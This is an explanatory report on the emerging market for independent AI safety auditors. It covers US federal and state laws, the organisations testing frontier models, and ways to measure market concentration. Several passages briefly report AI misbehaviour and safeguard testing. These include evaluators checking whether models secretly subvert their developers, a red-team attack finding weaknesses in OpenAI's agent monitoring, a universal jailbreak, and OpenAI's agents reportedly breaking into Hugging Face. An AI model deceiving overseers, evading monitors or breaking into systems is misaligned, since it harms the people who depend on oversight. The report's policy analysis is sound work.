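# The market for AI safety auditors: how many there are, how concentrated it may become, and how a government could measure it

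## What is an AI verifier, and why would a government review the market for them?

An AI verifier is an outside organisation that audits or assesses an AI company's systems or safety practices. It may be a business, a non-profit or a university group. The company that built the system (the developer) normally chooses and pays the verifier, much as a listed company pays the accountants who audit its books. Journalists often call the people who do this work evaluators. Statutes use the terms auditor, third-party verifier or, where a government has licensed or designated the organisation, independent verification organisation (IVO).

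Before 2026, no American state required a developer to hire an AI verifier. Illinois has now passed a law requiring yearly audits from 2028, and similar bills are before Congress and the New York legislature. Under all of these measures, private organisations do part of the oversight of advanced AI. That only works if there are enough competent organisations and they can displease a client without endangering their business. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would therefore require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to report every year on the market for IVOs.

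### What a verifier does

Verifiers do three different jobs. Suppose a developer has published a safety framework, a document explaining how it handles severe risks. In it, the developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help build a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above a set threshold.

A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what it promised. The auditor looks at whether staff ran the test, who read the result, and whether anyone released a model that should have been held back. Under section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act, the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with its framework, explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls. This is close to ordinary corporate auditing. A developer with a weak framework can still pass, because the audit only checks whether the developer followed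 it.

In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the developer's promise was good enough to begin with. The threshold may be too high, for example, or the test may miss the most dangerous kind of help. The standard in section 5 of the bill is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning the developer must have reduced the risks enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh what remains. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, serious misconduct without human oversight (such as a cyberattack), or escape from human control. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether a developer has met this standard. Under the bill, each assessor applying for a licence proposes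 its own benchmarks and metrics, and the government decides whether the plan is adequate.

Model testing means working directly with the system to find out what it can do and how it behaves. In the example, the tester is whoever asks the model the biology questions. The bill contains no separate licence for testers. A large developer must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess whether its models will cross its risk thresholds and whether its safeguards work. Every frontier developer must disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a new model.

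One engagement can involve several organisations, because an IVO may subcontract specialised parts of an assessment, and will often need to, while staying responsible for the whole. Evaluation guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues call for experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. They also recommend examining incentives inside the company. An organisation that is excellent at testing models may not know how to audit a chain of command, so a single count of "verifiers" can overstate how many a developer can choose from for any one job.

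### Who must hire whom

Of the five most important American texts on AI verifiers, three are laws and two are bills. Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the only one of the three laws that requires developers to hire an auditor. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) set out its terms in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, regulate verifiers but don't require developers to use them, as the final text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page and the digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page show. The two bills are the FRONTIER Act and the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), which went to the Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology on 29 July.

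| Text | Status | Who must hire a verifier | Which verifiers qualify | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | Bill | Large frontier developers: over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | A competent third party with no financial tie to the developer | One year after enactment, then yearly |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Bill | Very large frontier developers: over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | A federally licensed IVO | One year after the first licence for an IVO with capacity |
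| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Large frontier developers: revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | A competent independent third party | 1 January 2028, then yearly |
| New York A. 11636 | Bill | Large frontier developers, on the same revenue test as Illinois | Until the end of 2028, any verifier without a financial stake; after that, only accredited ones | 30 days after it becomes law, at the earliest |
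| California SB 813 | Law | Nobody | IVOs that the state has designated | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Nobody | Auditors on a state register | 1 January 2029 |

The federal bill applies to "frontier" models, those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and places more duties on larger developers. A very large developer would need both the yearly compliance audit and the IVO, which would carry out a continuous assessment and report to the government and the developer simultaneously at least every six months. The IVO would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Sections 4 and 5 of the FRONTIER Act do not bar one organisation from doing both jobs for the same client. Conflict-of-interest rules might, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would still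 have to write them.

Illinois has no licensing scheme for these auditors. The developer picks an auditor with demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety, and the auditor checks whether the developer is complying with all its duties under the Act. A developer that fails to get its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation, according to Levi and colleagues.

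The New York bill would give the verifier a slightly wider compliance job. Besides the framework, the verifier would examine whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk were consistent with the findings. A developer could use almost any verifier until the end of 2028. From 1 January 2029 it could use only verifiers accredited by the responsible state office, so the supply would drop suddenly if accreditation were slow.

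The final text of SB 813 requires California's existing Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for IVOs and procedures to suspend or terminate a designation. Many accounts of the law still describe an earlier version, which would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission for this work. The law does not require developers to engage an IVO or undergo an audit, but it gives them a mild incentive. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Designated IVOs must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but these reports fall well short of a market review.

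Under AB 1405, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered from 2029. A covered audit examines the controls a system needs to comply with state law. The law exempts licensed accountants and accounting firms that meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules, since they already answer to the California Board of Accountancy. That could make it a little easier for accounting firms to enter the market than for a new AI laboratory with no such licence.

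California may go further. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators to work inside the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. Connecticut has a pilot, and Virginia has a study.

Developers have also made their own promises. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedded evaluators of this kind, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026). Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an external auditor, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Such pledges create demand for verifiers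 well before the Illinois duty begins, and a review that counted only compulsory audits would miss that demand.

### What has happened to the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred the same day to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

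Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for safety rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain while a Republican holds the White House. If the present Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in January, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

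As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include third-party audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version gives the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what this clause targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a revised summary under which state laws more protective than the federal law would remain in force. She had not released the full revised text by the end of November, so the July version still has the latest available wording on the market report.

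Whether stronger state laws survive matters for measuring the market. If they do, auditors with no federal licence could work in Illinois alongside federally licensed IVOs, and the same developers would pay both.

Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, another House Democrat, wants the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release. He argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A market review would help establish whether he is right about capacity.

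### Why the market needs watching

A law that requires companies to buy a service works only if somebody sells it. The FRONTIER Act therefore ties the duty to hire an IVO to the date on which the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". Licensing a single small IVO with room for one client would set that date for every very large developer in the country.

Having few IVOs would also make it harder for the regulator to discipline them. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on certain findings. One is that models it verified fell short of acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had caught the failure and the developer ignored its advice. If there were only two IVOs, the clients of one that lost its licence might have nowhere else to go, which would give the regulator a reason to overlook the failure.

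Verifiers that depend on developers for pay or access may also soften their findings. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assemblymember behind both of the state's new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators admit to choosing their words carefully because they hope the developer will "let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the situation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. The equivalent for AI developers is auditor shopping, which means choosing a verifier because it is expected to give a favourable result. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. In a September letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators proposed that developers give several evaluation groups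 the same level of access as their own safety staff.

Fathom (2026) is the non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes, with a government that can revoke the licence of any whose work proves inadequate. Because Fathom promotes the model, its confidence in competition is not independent evidence that such a market will form. Competition could also worsen the problem Siegel-Singh warns about, since a developer with more verifiers to choose from can more easily shop for a lenient one. A government needs regular information about the market to tell whether competition is doing more to improve verification or to encourage this shopping.

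### What section 7 asks for

Section 7 of the FRONTIER Act would make the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, responsible for that information. The first report would fall due within a year of enactment and then one would follow every year, addressed to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Each would have to cover:

- the number of licensed IVOs;
- their capacity to meet the demand for assessments;
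- barriers to entry, meaning costs, rules or lack of access that keep capable organisations out, and anything else that affects the growth of a "competitive and robust" market;
- how independent IVOs are from the AI industry, and what threatens that independence;
- recommendations for changes in law or administration that would help to secure it.

The report covers only IVOs with a licence under section 5, so it leaves out the firms that perform compliance audits under section 4(c). It also leaves out specialist testers, unless they hold a licence too. The required recommendations concern only independence, so GAO would have to describe barriers to entry but would not have to suggest how to lower them.

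GAO's first report is due within 365 days of enactment, which might also be too early to describe much of a market. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. If the Under Secretary took all 180 days and licensed a capable IVO on the last day, very large developers would have to hire one by about day 545. GAO could count licences and ask applicants about their plans, but it might find few or no completed assessments.

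Subdivision 10 of New York's bill, A. 11636, would instead have the state office review its verification rules every year and, where it thought this necessary, update them to account for changes in the market for verifiers. The office could change the accreditation rules itself, whereas GAO can only inform Congress. But the subdivision does not require the office to publish what it learns about the market, nor does it specify what to measure.

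### How to measure concentration

Section 7 also leaves out any measure of concentration, the extent to which a few firms hold most of the work. Economists have two standard measures, both based on market shares. The simplest way to calculate a verifier's share is to divide its number of engagements by the total for all verifiers. An engagement is one contract under which one verifier audits or assesses one developer for one period.

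The concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest firms, most often the largest four (CR4). The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's share in per cent, s₂ the second's, and so on up to the last of the n firms. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero.

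In an invented market with ten engagements, four verifiers hold four, three, two and one of them. Their shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, so the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the leader instead held seven engagements and the others one each, the HHI would be 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 5,200. CR4, the combined share of the four largest firms, is 100 per cent in both cases, as it is in any market with four verifiers or fewer. The number of licensed IVOs, the only figure that section 7 expressly requires, is also four in both cases.

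## How many organisations can verify advanced AI systems today?

A government needs a list of the firms in a market before it can calculate their market shares. The list of AI verifiers could be empty or very long, depending on which organisations count as verifiers. No organisation holds a federal licence to verify advanced AI. At least eight private organisations worked on the models or safeguards of leading American developers in 2026, or signed up to do so. Only one of them has come close to auditing a developer against the developer's own safety framework. A larger group of firms sells some form of AI checking, but few of them could do it for a frontier developer.

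### Verifiers with a government licence

The federal count is zero because the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The state count is almost certainly zero too, since Illinois has no licensing scheme and California must write its criteria before it can designate any IVOs. On 18 September Newsom ordered faster work on the criteria, which brought some deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The first designations still seem unlikely before 2027.

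If GAO filed its first market report today, it would record no licensed IVOs, although several organisations already do some of the work an IVO would do.

### Organisations that have tested frontier models

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, a report that includes results from safety testing. The cards can contain very little about how outside testers reached their results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some testers publish full reports of their own. Those reports, together with company announcements and press coverage, show ten organisations that worked for or with Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI in 2026, or agreed to:

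| Organisation | Kind | What it tested or agreed to test | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Models' ability to act autonomously; risk of losing control of AI agents; internal monitoring | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Specialist evaluator | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | OpenAI |
| Transluce | Non-profit | Quality and coverage of the developer's own alignment tests | OpenAI |
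| Redwood Research | Non-profit | Internal monitoring of AI agents | OpenAI |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Biology capabilities | OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Company | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Consulting firm | Safeguards, and whether models act in line with human values | Anthropic |
| Vals AI | Company | Performance on professional tasks, such as legal and financial work | All four, by its own account |
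| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government | Hacking ability, safeguards and other risks | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government | Models before release | OpenAI and others |

Vals AI has the weakest claim to a place in the table. Its chief executive wrote in *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026) that model cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had cited the company's results. A citation doesn't show that Vals saw a model before release or looked for dangerous behaviour. Excluding Vals would reduce the number of private organisations from eight to seven.

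Both figures are minimums, because nobody has to disclose every tester. The security firm Irregular, for example, tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 under its former name, Pattern Labs, and may well have tested newer models too.

METR's name comes up most often. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve evaluations it has carried out in partnership with a developer since 2023, all of them on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The latest were of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a separate project, its first Frontier Risk Report.

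AISI comes next, having tested models from three of the four developers. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and took part in pre-release testing of Anthropic's models until September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

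Five of the eight private organisations are listed only for OpenAI, and Faculty is listed only for Anthropic. The total of eight therefore does not show how much developers differ in their choice of evaluators. OpenAI has several known evaluators to choose from for several kinds of test, while METR is the only tester in the table with known access to Meta's internal models. Meta may have used others without naming them, but a regulator relying on public information could not tell.

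Many of the same organisations also appear from year to year. OpenAI said in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had worked with the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. All except Pattern Labs also appear in the 2026 table. The newer organisations have mostly brought new specialisms, such as Goodfire's study of what happens inside a model, so they do not directly replace the older ones.

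An organisation in the table may have spent only a few days on an evaluation. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, so SecureBio narrowed its assessment, but it then got only four days. According to NPR, AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

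Some evaluators think that testing a model just before public release is too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". A developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months before the public does, and an AI agent can cause damage in that time. An organisation that can run a set of questions on a finished model may not be equipped to examine one in training, so a shift to earlier testing could reduce the number of capable verifiers.

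### Organisations that have audited a developer's framework

The public record contains only one organisation, METR, that has completed a compliance audit of a frontier developer on a generous definition, and none that has done so on a strict one.

Since October 2025 METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company sets out the dangers it sees in its models and how it handles them. The most recent, from October and November 2026, each cover one section of Anthropic's August report. One section deals with the risk that AI will automate AI research, and the other with models that act against their instructions when the stakes are high. These reviews provide an outside judgement, but reviewing a section of a risk report is a narrower job than checking every commitment in a framework.

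None of the four organisations in OpenAI's newest safety agreements will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI signed the contracts on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it calls embedded assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests have gaps. Both assessments could find serious problems.

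The terms also fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The limits on access to staff and their messages matter a great deal for a compliance audit, because the auditor needs to find out who saw a test result and what they did about it. That information is more likely to be in staff messages than in the model.

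Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to press for proper audits. He and more than 30 other experts proposed four levels of assurance, from limited outside testing with restricted access at Level 1 to checks strong enough to support an international treaty at Level 4. They put current practice at roughly Level 1, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. A count of auditors could easily include AVERI by mistake. It is prominent in debates about auditing, but it mainly argues for audits and develops standards for them. It had raised $7.5 million when it launched and wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff.

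### Firms that sell AI assurance of any kind

AI assurance is the trade of checking that AI systems do what their makers or users claim. It includes both consultants who look for bias in a bank's lending software and METR's work on the most powerful models. The UK government published a study of its AI assurance market in 2024. California's register of auditors will provide a partial count from 2029. According to Mondaq, each entry in the register will list the auditor's services, its certifications and the laws it audits against.

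The total number of AI assurance firms would be a poor guide to how many can verify frontier models. Most businesses that buy assurance want to know whether a particular product is accurate, fair or lawful. A frontier developer's auditor has to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether the company's staff would notice an AI agent hiding what it had done. It also has to protect secrets that rival companies and foreign governments would like to steal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, accepts that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Its members have an interest in how strictly governments regulate testing, but Kevin Werbach, an independent observer who runs an AI accountability research group at the University of Pennsylvania, also told CNBC (2026) that the system of evaluators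 is "not robust enough right now".

California's register could easily make the supply of auditors look larger than it is. If 200 firms signed up but only six could audit a frontier developer, the register would list 200. A market review would need to ask each firm which developers it had worked for and what it had done for them.

### Non-profit and specialist evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as a project within another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It also developed an early version of the approach behind today's safety frameworks, in which a company strengthens its safeguards as its models become more capable. METR therefore has unusual expertise in judging these frameworks, but it would be judging an approach it helped to create.

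In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC reported that METR's tax filing showed contributions of $13.6 million for the whole of 2024. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since donors may pay out a commitment over several years, but METR clearly has far more money than it did in 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its website lists 27 technical staff and six operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy teams.

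The money comes from foundations, individual donors and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, whereas AVERI has accepted donations from people who work at leading AI companies. But developers do give METR large amounts of free model access, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged in a report that this access and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

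METR's rules against charging developers protect its independence but make the market harder to measure. For example, METR did not charge OpenAI for investigating the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a table ranking verifiers by fees from developers, METR would show zero, even though it is the most widely used private evaluator.

METR's engagements can be small. Two METR employees and a contractor produced the Hugging Face report. In another exercise, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. Small teams can do useful work, but a yearly audit of a whole company is a much larger job. METR has also had security problems. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's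 systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Apollo Research specialises in models that deceive or undermine the people in charge of them. It will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to thezvi. The reports will cover whether training encouraged models to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would detect an attempt. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

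Six people is a large commitment for a specialist evaluator. If a yearly audit needed a team of the same size for just as long, that team could complete at most three a year, even if it did nothing else. An evaluator could train more teams, but developers also want to hire the people it would need.

Transluce is a non-profit research group that works on methods for understanding AI systems. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Transluce's first engagement at OpenAI lasts six weeks, and the two organisations intend to hold a second of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would then have deeper access, including to information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. It won't be able to tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

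### Commercial evaluators

Vals AI sells tests of how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. It keeps its questions private so that developers can't train their models on the answers. In August 2026 it raised $40 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, at a valuation of $400 million. Krishnan reported that revenue had grown eightfold compared with the whole of 2025 and that the team had tripled in six months. He didn't give revenue in dollars, and the company started from a small base, with eight employees at the start of the year and roughly 30 by October, according to CNBC.

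Inc. Russia reports that developers pay Vals to test their models, and that Krishnan compares this with students paying to sit the SAT, the American college entrance exam. But a large developer could probably do real damage to Vals, a company of 30 people, by taking its business elsewhere, which a single student couldn't do to the exam board.

Vals could become a safety verifier. When it announced its funding, it also announced benchmarks for hacking and for AI that speeds up its own development. But its main product is currently evidence about which model does a job best, so counting it as a full competitor to METR would overstate the supply of safety verifiers.

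Irregular is closer to frontier safety work, as its role in testing o3 suggests. Goodfire is harder to classify. It will analyse OpenAI's models during training and publish some of what it learns, but its findings will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi, who also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The sale would have removed an independent supplier from the market.

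### Consulting and accounting firms

Large professional firms could add staff to this market faster than any non-profit. The consulting company Accenture is the first to take a visible role. In September Anthropic announced that it would embed people from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and give them access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic supports pooled funding but is paying for this work directly because, it said, the work is urgent.

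Accenture has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools in large companies, NPR reports. That deal could rule Accenture out as Anthropic's compliance auditor under the FRONTIER Act. Neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. A firm big enough to staff many audits is also likely to have other business with AI companies, so independence rules may most often exclude the largest potential auditors.

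None of the ten organisations in the table is an accounting firm. Accountants know how to inspect records, interview staff and test whether a company follows its own procedures, which is much of the work in a compliance audit. They would probably need to hire or subcontract experts to judge the technical evidence. Illinois requires expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could plausibly enter the market by partnering with a specialist evaluator.

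### Government institutes

AISI and CAISI test models for their governments, and developers can't hire them as auditors, so a market review should list them separately from the verifiers it counts. They still affect the market. AISI, for example, helps fund METR, a private tester.

AISI has the technical skill to find problems that developers miss. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the model's safeguards, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI was still free to release the model, and it did so.

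The institute's access is voluntary too, and politics can interrupt it. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before the release on 1 September. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. When AISI began work on Gemini 4 Argon in October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that the institute could test the latest models. But he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

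## How should a verifier's share of the market be measured?

Reviewers have to decide which services belong to the market, and what unit to count them in, before they can calculate a verifier's share. Both decisions can greatly change the result. In the invented market below, the leading verifier has a third of the work measured in one unit and seven eighths measured in another.

### Which services belong in one market

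Competition lawyers define a market by asking what customers would switch to, usually with the hypothetical monopolist test. The analyst supposes that a single firm controls the whole supply of a service and raises the price by a small but lasting amount, typically 5 per cent. If so many customers would switch to something else that the firm would lose money by raising the price, the service is not a market on its own. The analyst then adds the closest substitute and repeats the test until the monopolist could profit from the increase. Where there are too few prices to do this properly, as there are for AI verification, analysts use other evidence of what customers treat as substitutes.

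If a compliance audit costs $2 million, a 5 per cent price increase would add $100,000. Under the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer couldn't avoid the increase by buying a capability test instead, because the law would still require the audit. The penalty for going without one would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Almost any developer would pay the extra $100,000, so compliance audits qualify as a separate market under the price-increase test.

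Adequacy assessments also pass this test, because a very large developer would need one in addition to its compliance audit. The two jobs overlap. After each assessment, the developer must send the government a summary that includes the IVO's view on whether the developer conformed to its framework, which is close to what the compliance auditor reports. But a developer can't replace one with the other as long as the law requires both.

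Developers have more freedom with capability tests. If the price rose, they could narrow the outside test and do more of the work themselves. The tests are also poor substitutes for one another, since a biology evaluator can't do the job of a hacking expert. Capability testing may therefore be several small markets.

On the sellers' side, a licensed IVO with the right skills could also take on compliance audits, so it puts some pressure on compliance auditors' prices even before it has a client. An auditor without a licence puts no such pressure on IVOs, because it can't sell adequacy assessments.

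Regulators sometimes group services that aren't substitutes. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) says the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, objected to the hospital group OhioHealth's plan to buy Fairfield Medical Center. One concern was that the deal would raise OhioHealth's share of inpatient admissions in and around Fairfield County, Ohio. Those admissions include treatments that can't replace each other, such as heart operations and hip replacements, but a single share still makes sense if the same hospitals offer both to the same local patients.

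AI verification doesn't meet that condition, because most organisations that test models have no record of auditing a developer's framework. Grouping the services could therefore conceal a monopoly. If nine testers each had two capability-testing contracts and one IVO had the only two adequacy assessments, each of the ten organisations would have 10 per cent of the combined market. The combined market's HHI, the sum of the squared percentage shares, would be only 1,000, while the HHI for adequacy assessments alone would be 10,000.

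A review should therefore treat the three jobs as at least three markets.

### What to count

The choice of unit is harder, because each of the obvious ones gives a reasonable answer to a different question. In this invented market, six developers each buy one compliance audit a year from one of four verifiers, W, X, Y and Z:

| Developer | Verifier | Fee ($ million) | Staff hours | Developer's AI spending ($ billion) |
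|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | 10 | 16,000 | 40 |
| 2 | W | 8 | 14,000 | 30 |
| 3 | X | 2 | 5,000 | 4 |
| 4 | X | 2 | 5,000 | 3 |
| 5 | Y | 1 | 5,000 | 2 |
| 6 | Z | 1 | 5,000 | 1 |

The fees add up to $24 million. W receives $18 million of that, or 75 per cent, although it has only two of the six engagements. The four units give these shares:

| Unit | W | X | Y | Z | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
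| Engagements | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 2,778 |
| Staff hours | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 4,200 |
| Fees | 75% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 5,938 |
| Size of developers audited | 87.5% | 8.8% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 7,741 |

By engagements, W and X are equals. By every other measure W dominates.

**Engagements** are the easiest unit to observe from outside, and they show how many developers rely on each verifier. But counting them gives a $1 million audit the same weight as a $10 million one. The reviewer also needs a strict definition of an engagement, because an IVO could report more often than the FRONTIER Act's minimum and the government could order extra assessments at any time. Counting reports would make an IVO that reported monthly look six times as busy as one that reported twice a year.

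Counting contracts can give a misleading measure of concentration when several verifiers work for the same developer, as four now do at OpenAI. Suppose developer 1 keeps W as its auditor but also gives three specialists small contracts worth $200,000 each, bringing the total number of engagements to nine. W's share drops from 33 to 22 per cent and the HHI falls from 2,778 to 1,605, although W is doing the same work as before. Measured by fees, the HHI falls only from 5,938 to about 5,653. One solution is to give each developer a weight of one and divide it among its verifiers according to the hours they worked. If W did 85 per cent of the hours at developer 1 and each specialist did 5 per cent, the HHI by engagements would be about 2,619, much closer to the original 2,778.

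Subcontracting causes the opposite problem, because a count of main contracts leaves out the specialists that an IVO hires. Four IVOs could look like healthy competitors while all sending their biology work to the same organisation. If that organisation closed, none of the four could finish an assessment.

**Fees** are the usual basis for market shares in other industries, and they show which verifiers are earning enough to grow. Their serious weakness here is that they exclude unpaid work. The FRONTIER Act says that a developer "may compensate" its compliance auditor, so a free audit would be lawful. If W were a non-profit that didn't charge, like METR, total fees in the example would be $6 million and W's share would be zero. X would appear to lead the market with a two-thirds share, even though W still audited the two largest developers.

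Fees also combine the amount of work with its price. In the example, W earns $600 an hour and Y earns $200. If W used its strong position to double its prices and kept both clients, its share by fees would rise from 75 to 86 per cent even though it did no more auditing.

**Staff hours** avoid both problems, since an hour counts the same whether or not anyone pays for it. They also distinguish large jobs from small ones. If everyone worked full time, Apollo Research's engagement at OpenAI, which took six people four months, was about 17 times as large as the attack on the company's monitoring system, which took two people three weeks. But the smaller job still found new weaknesses, so hours are a poor guide to how much a verifier discovers. They also make a slow verifier look bigger than a quick one and undercount work that software does overnight.

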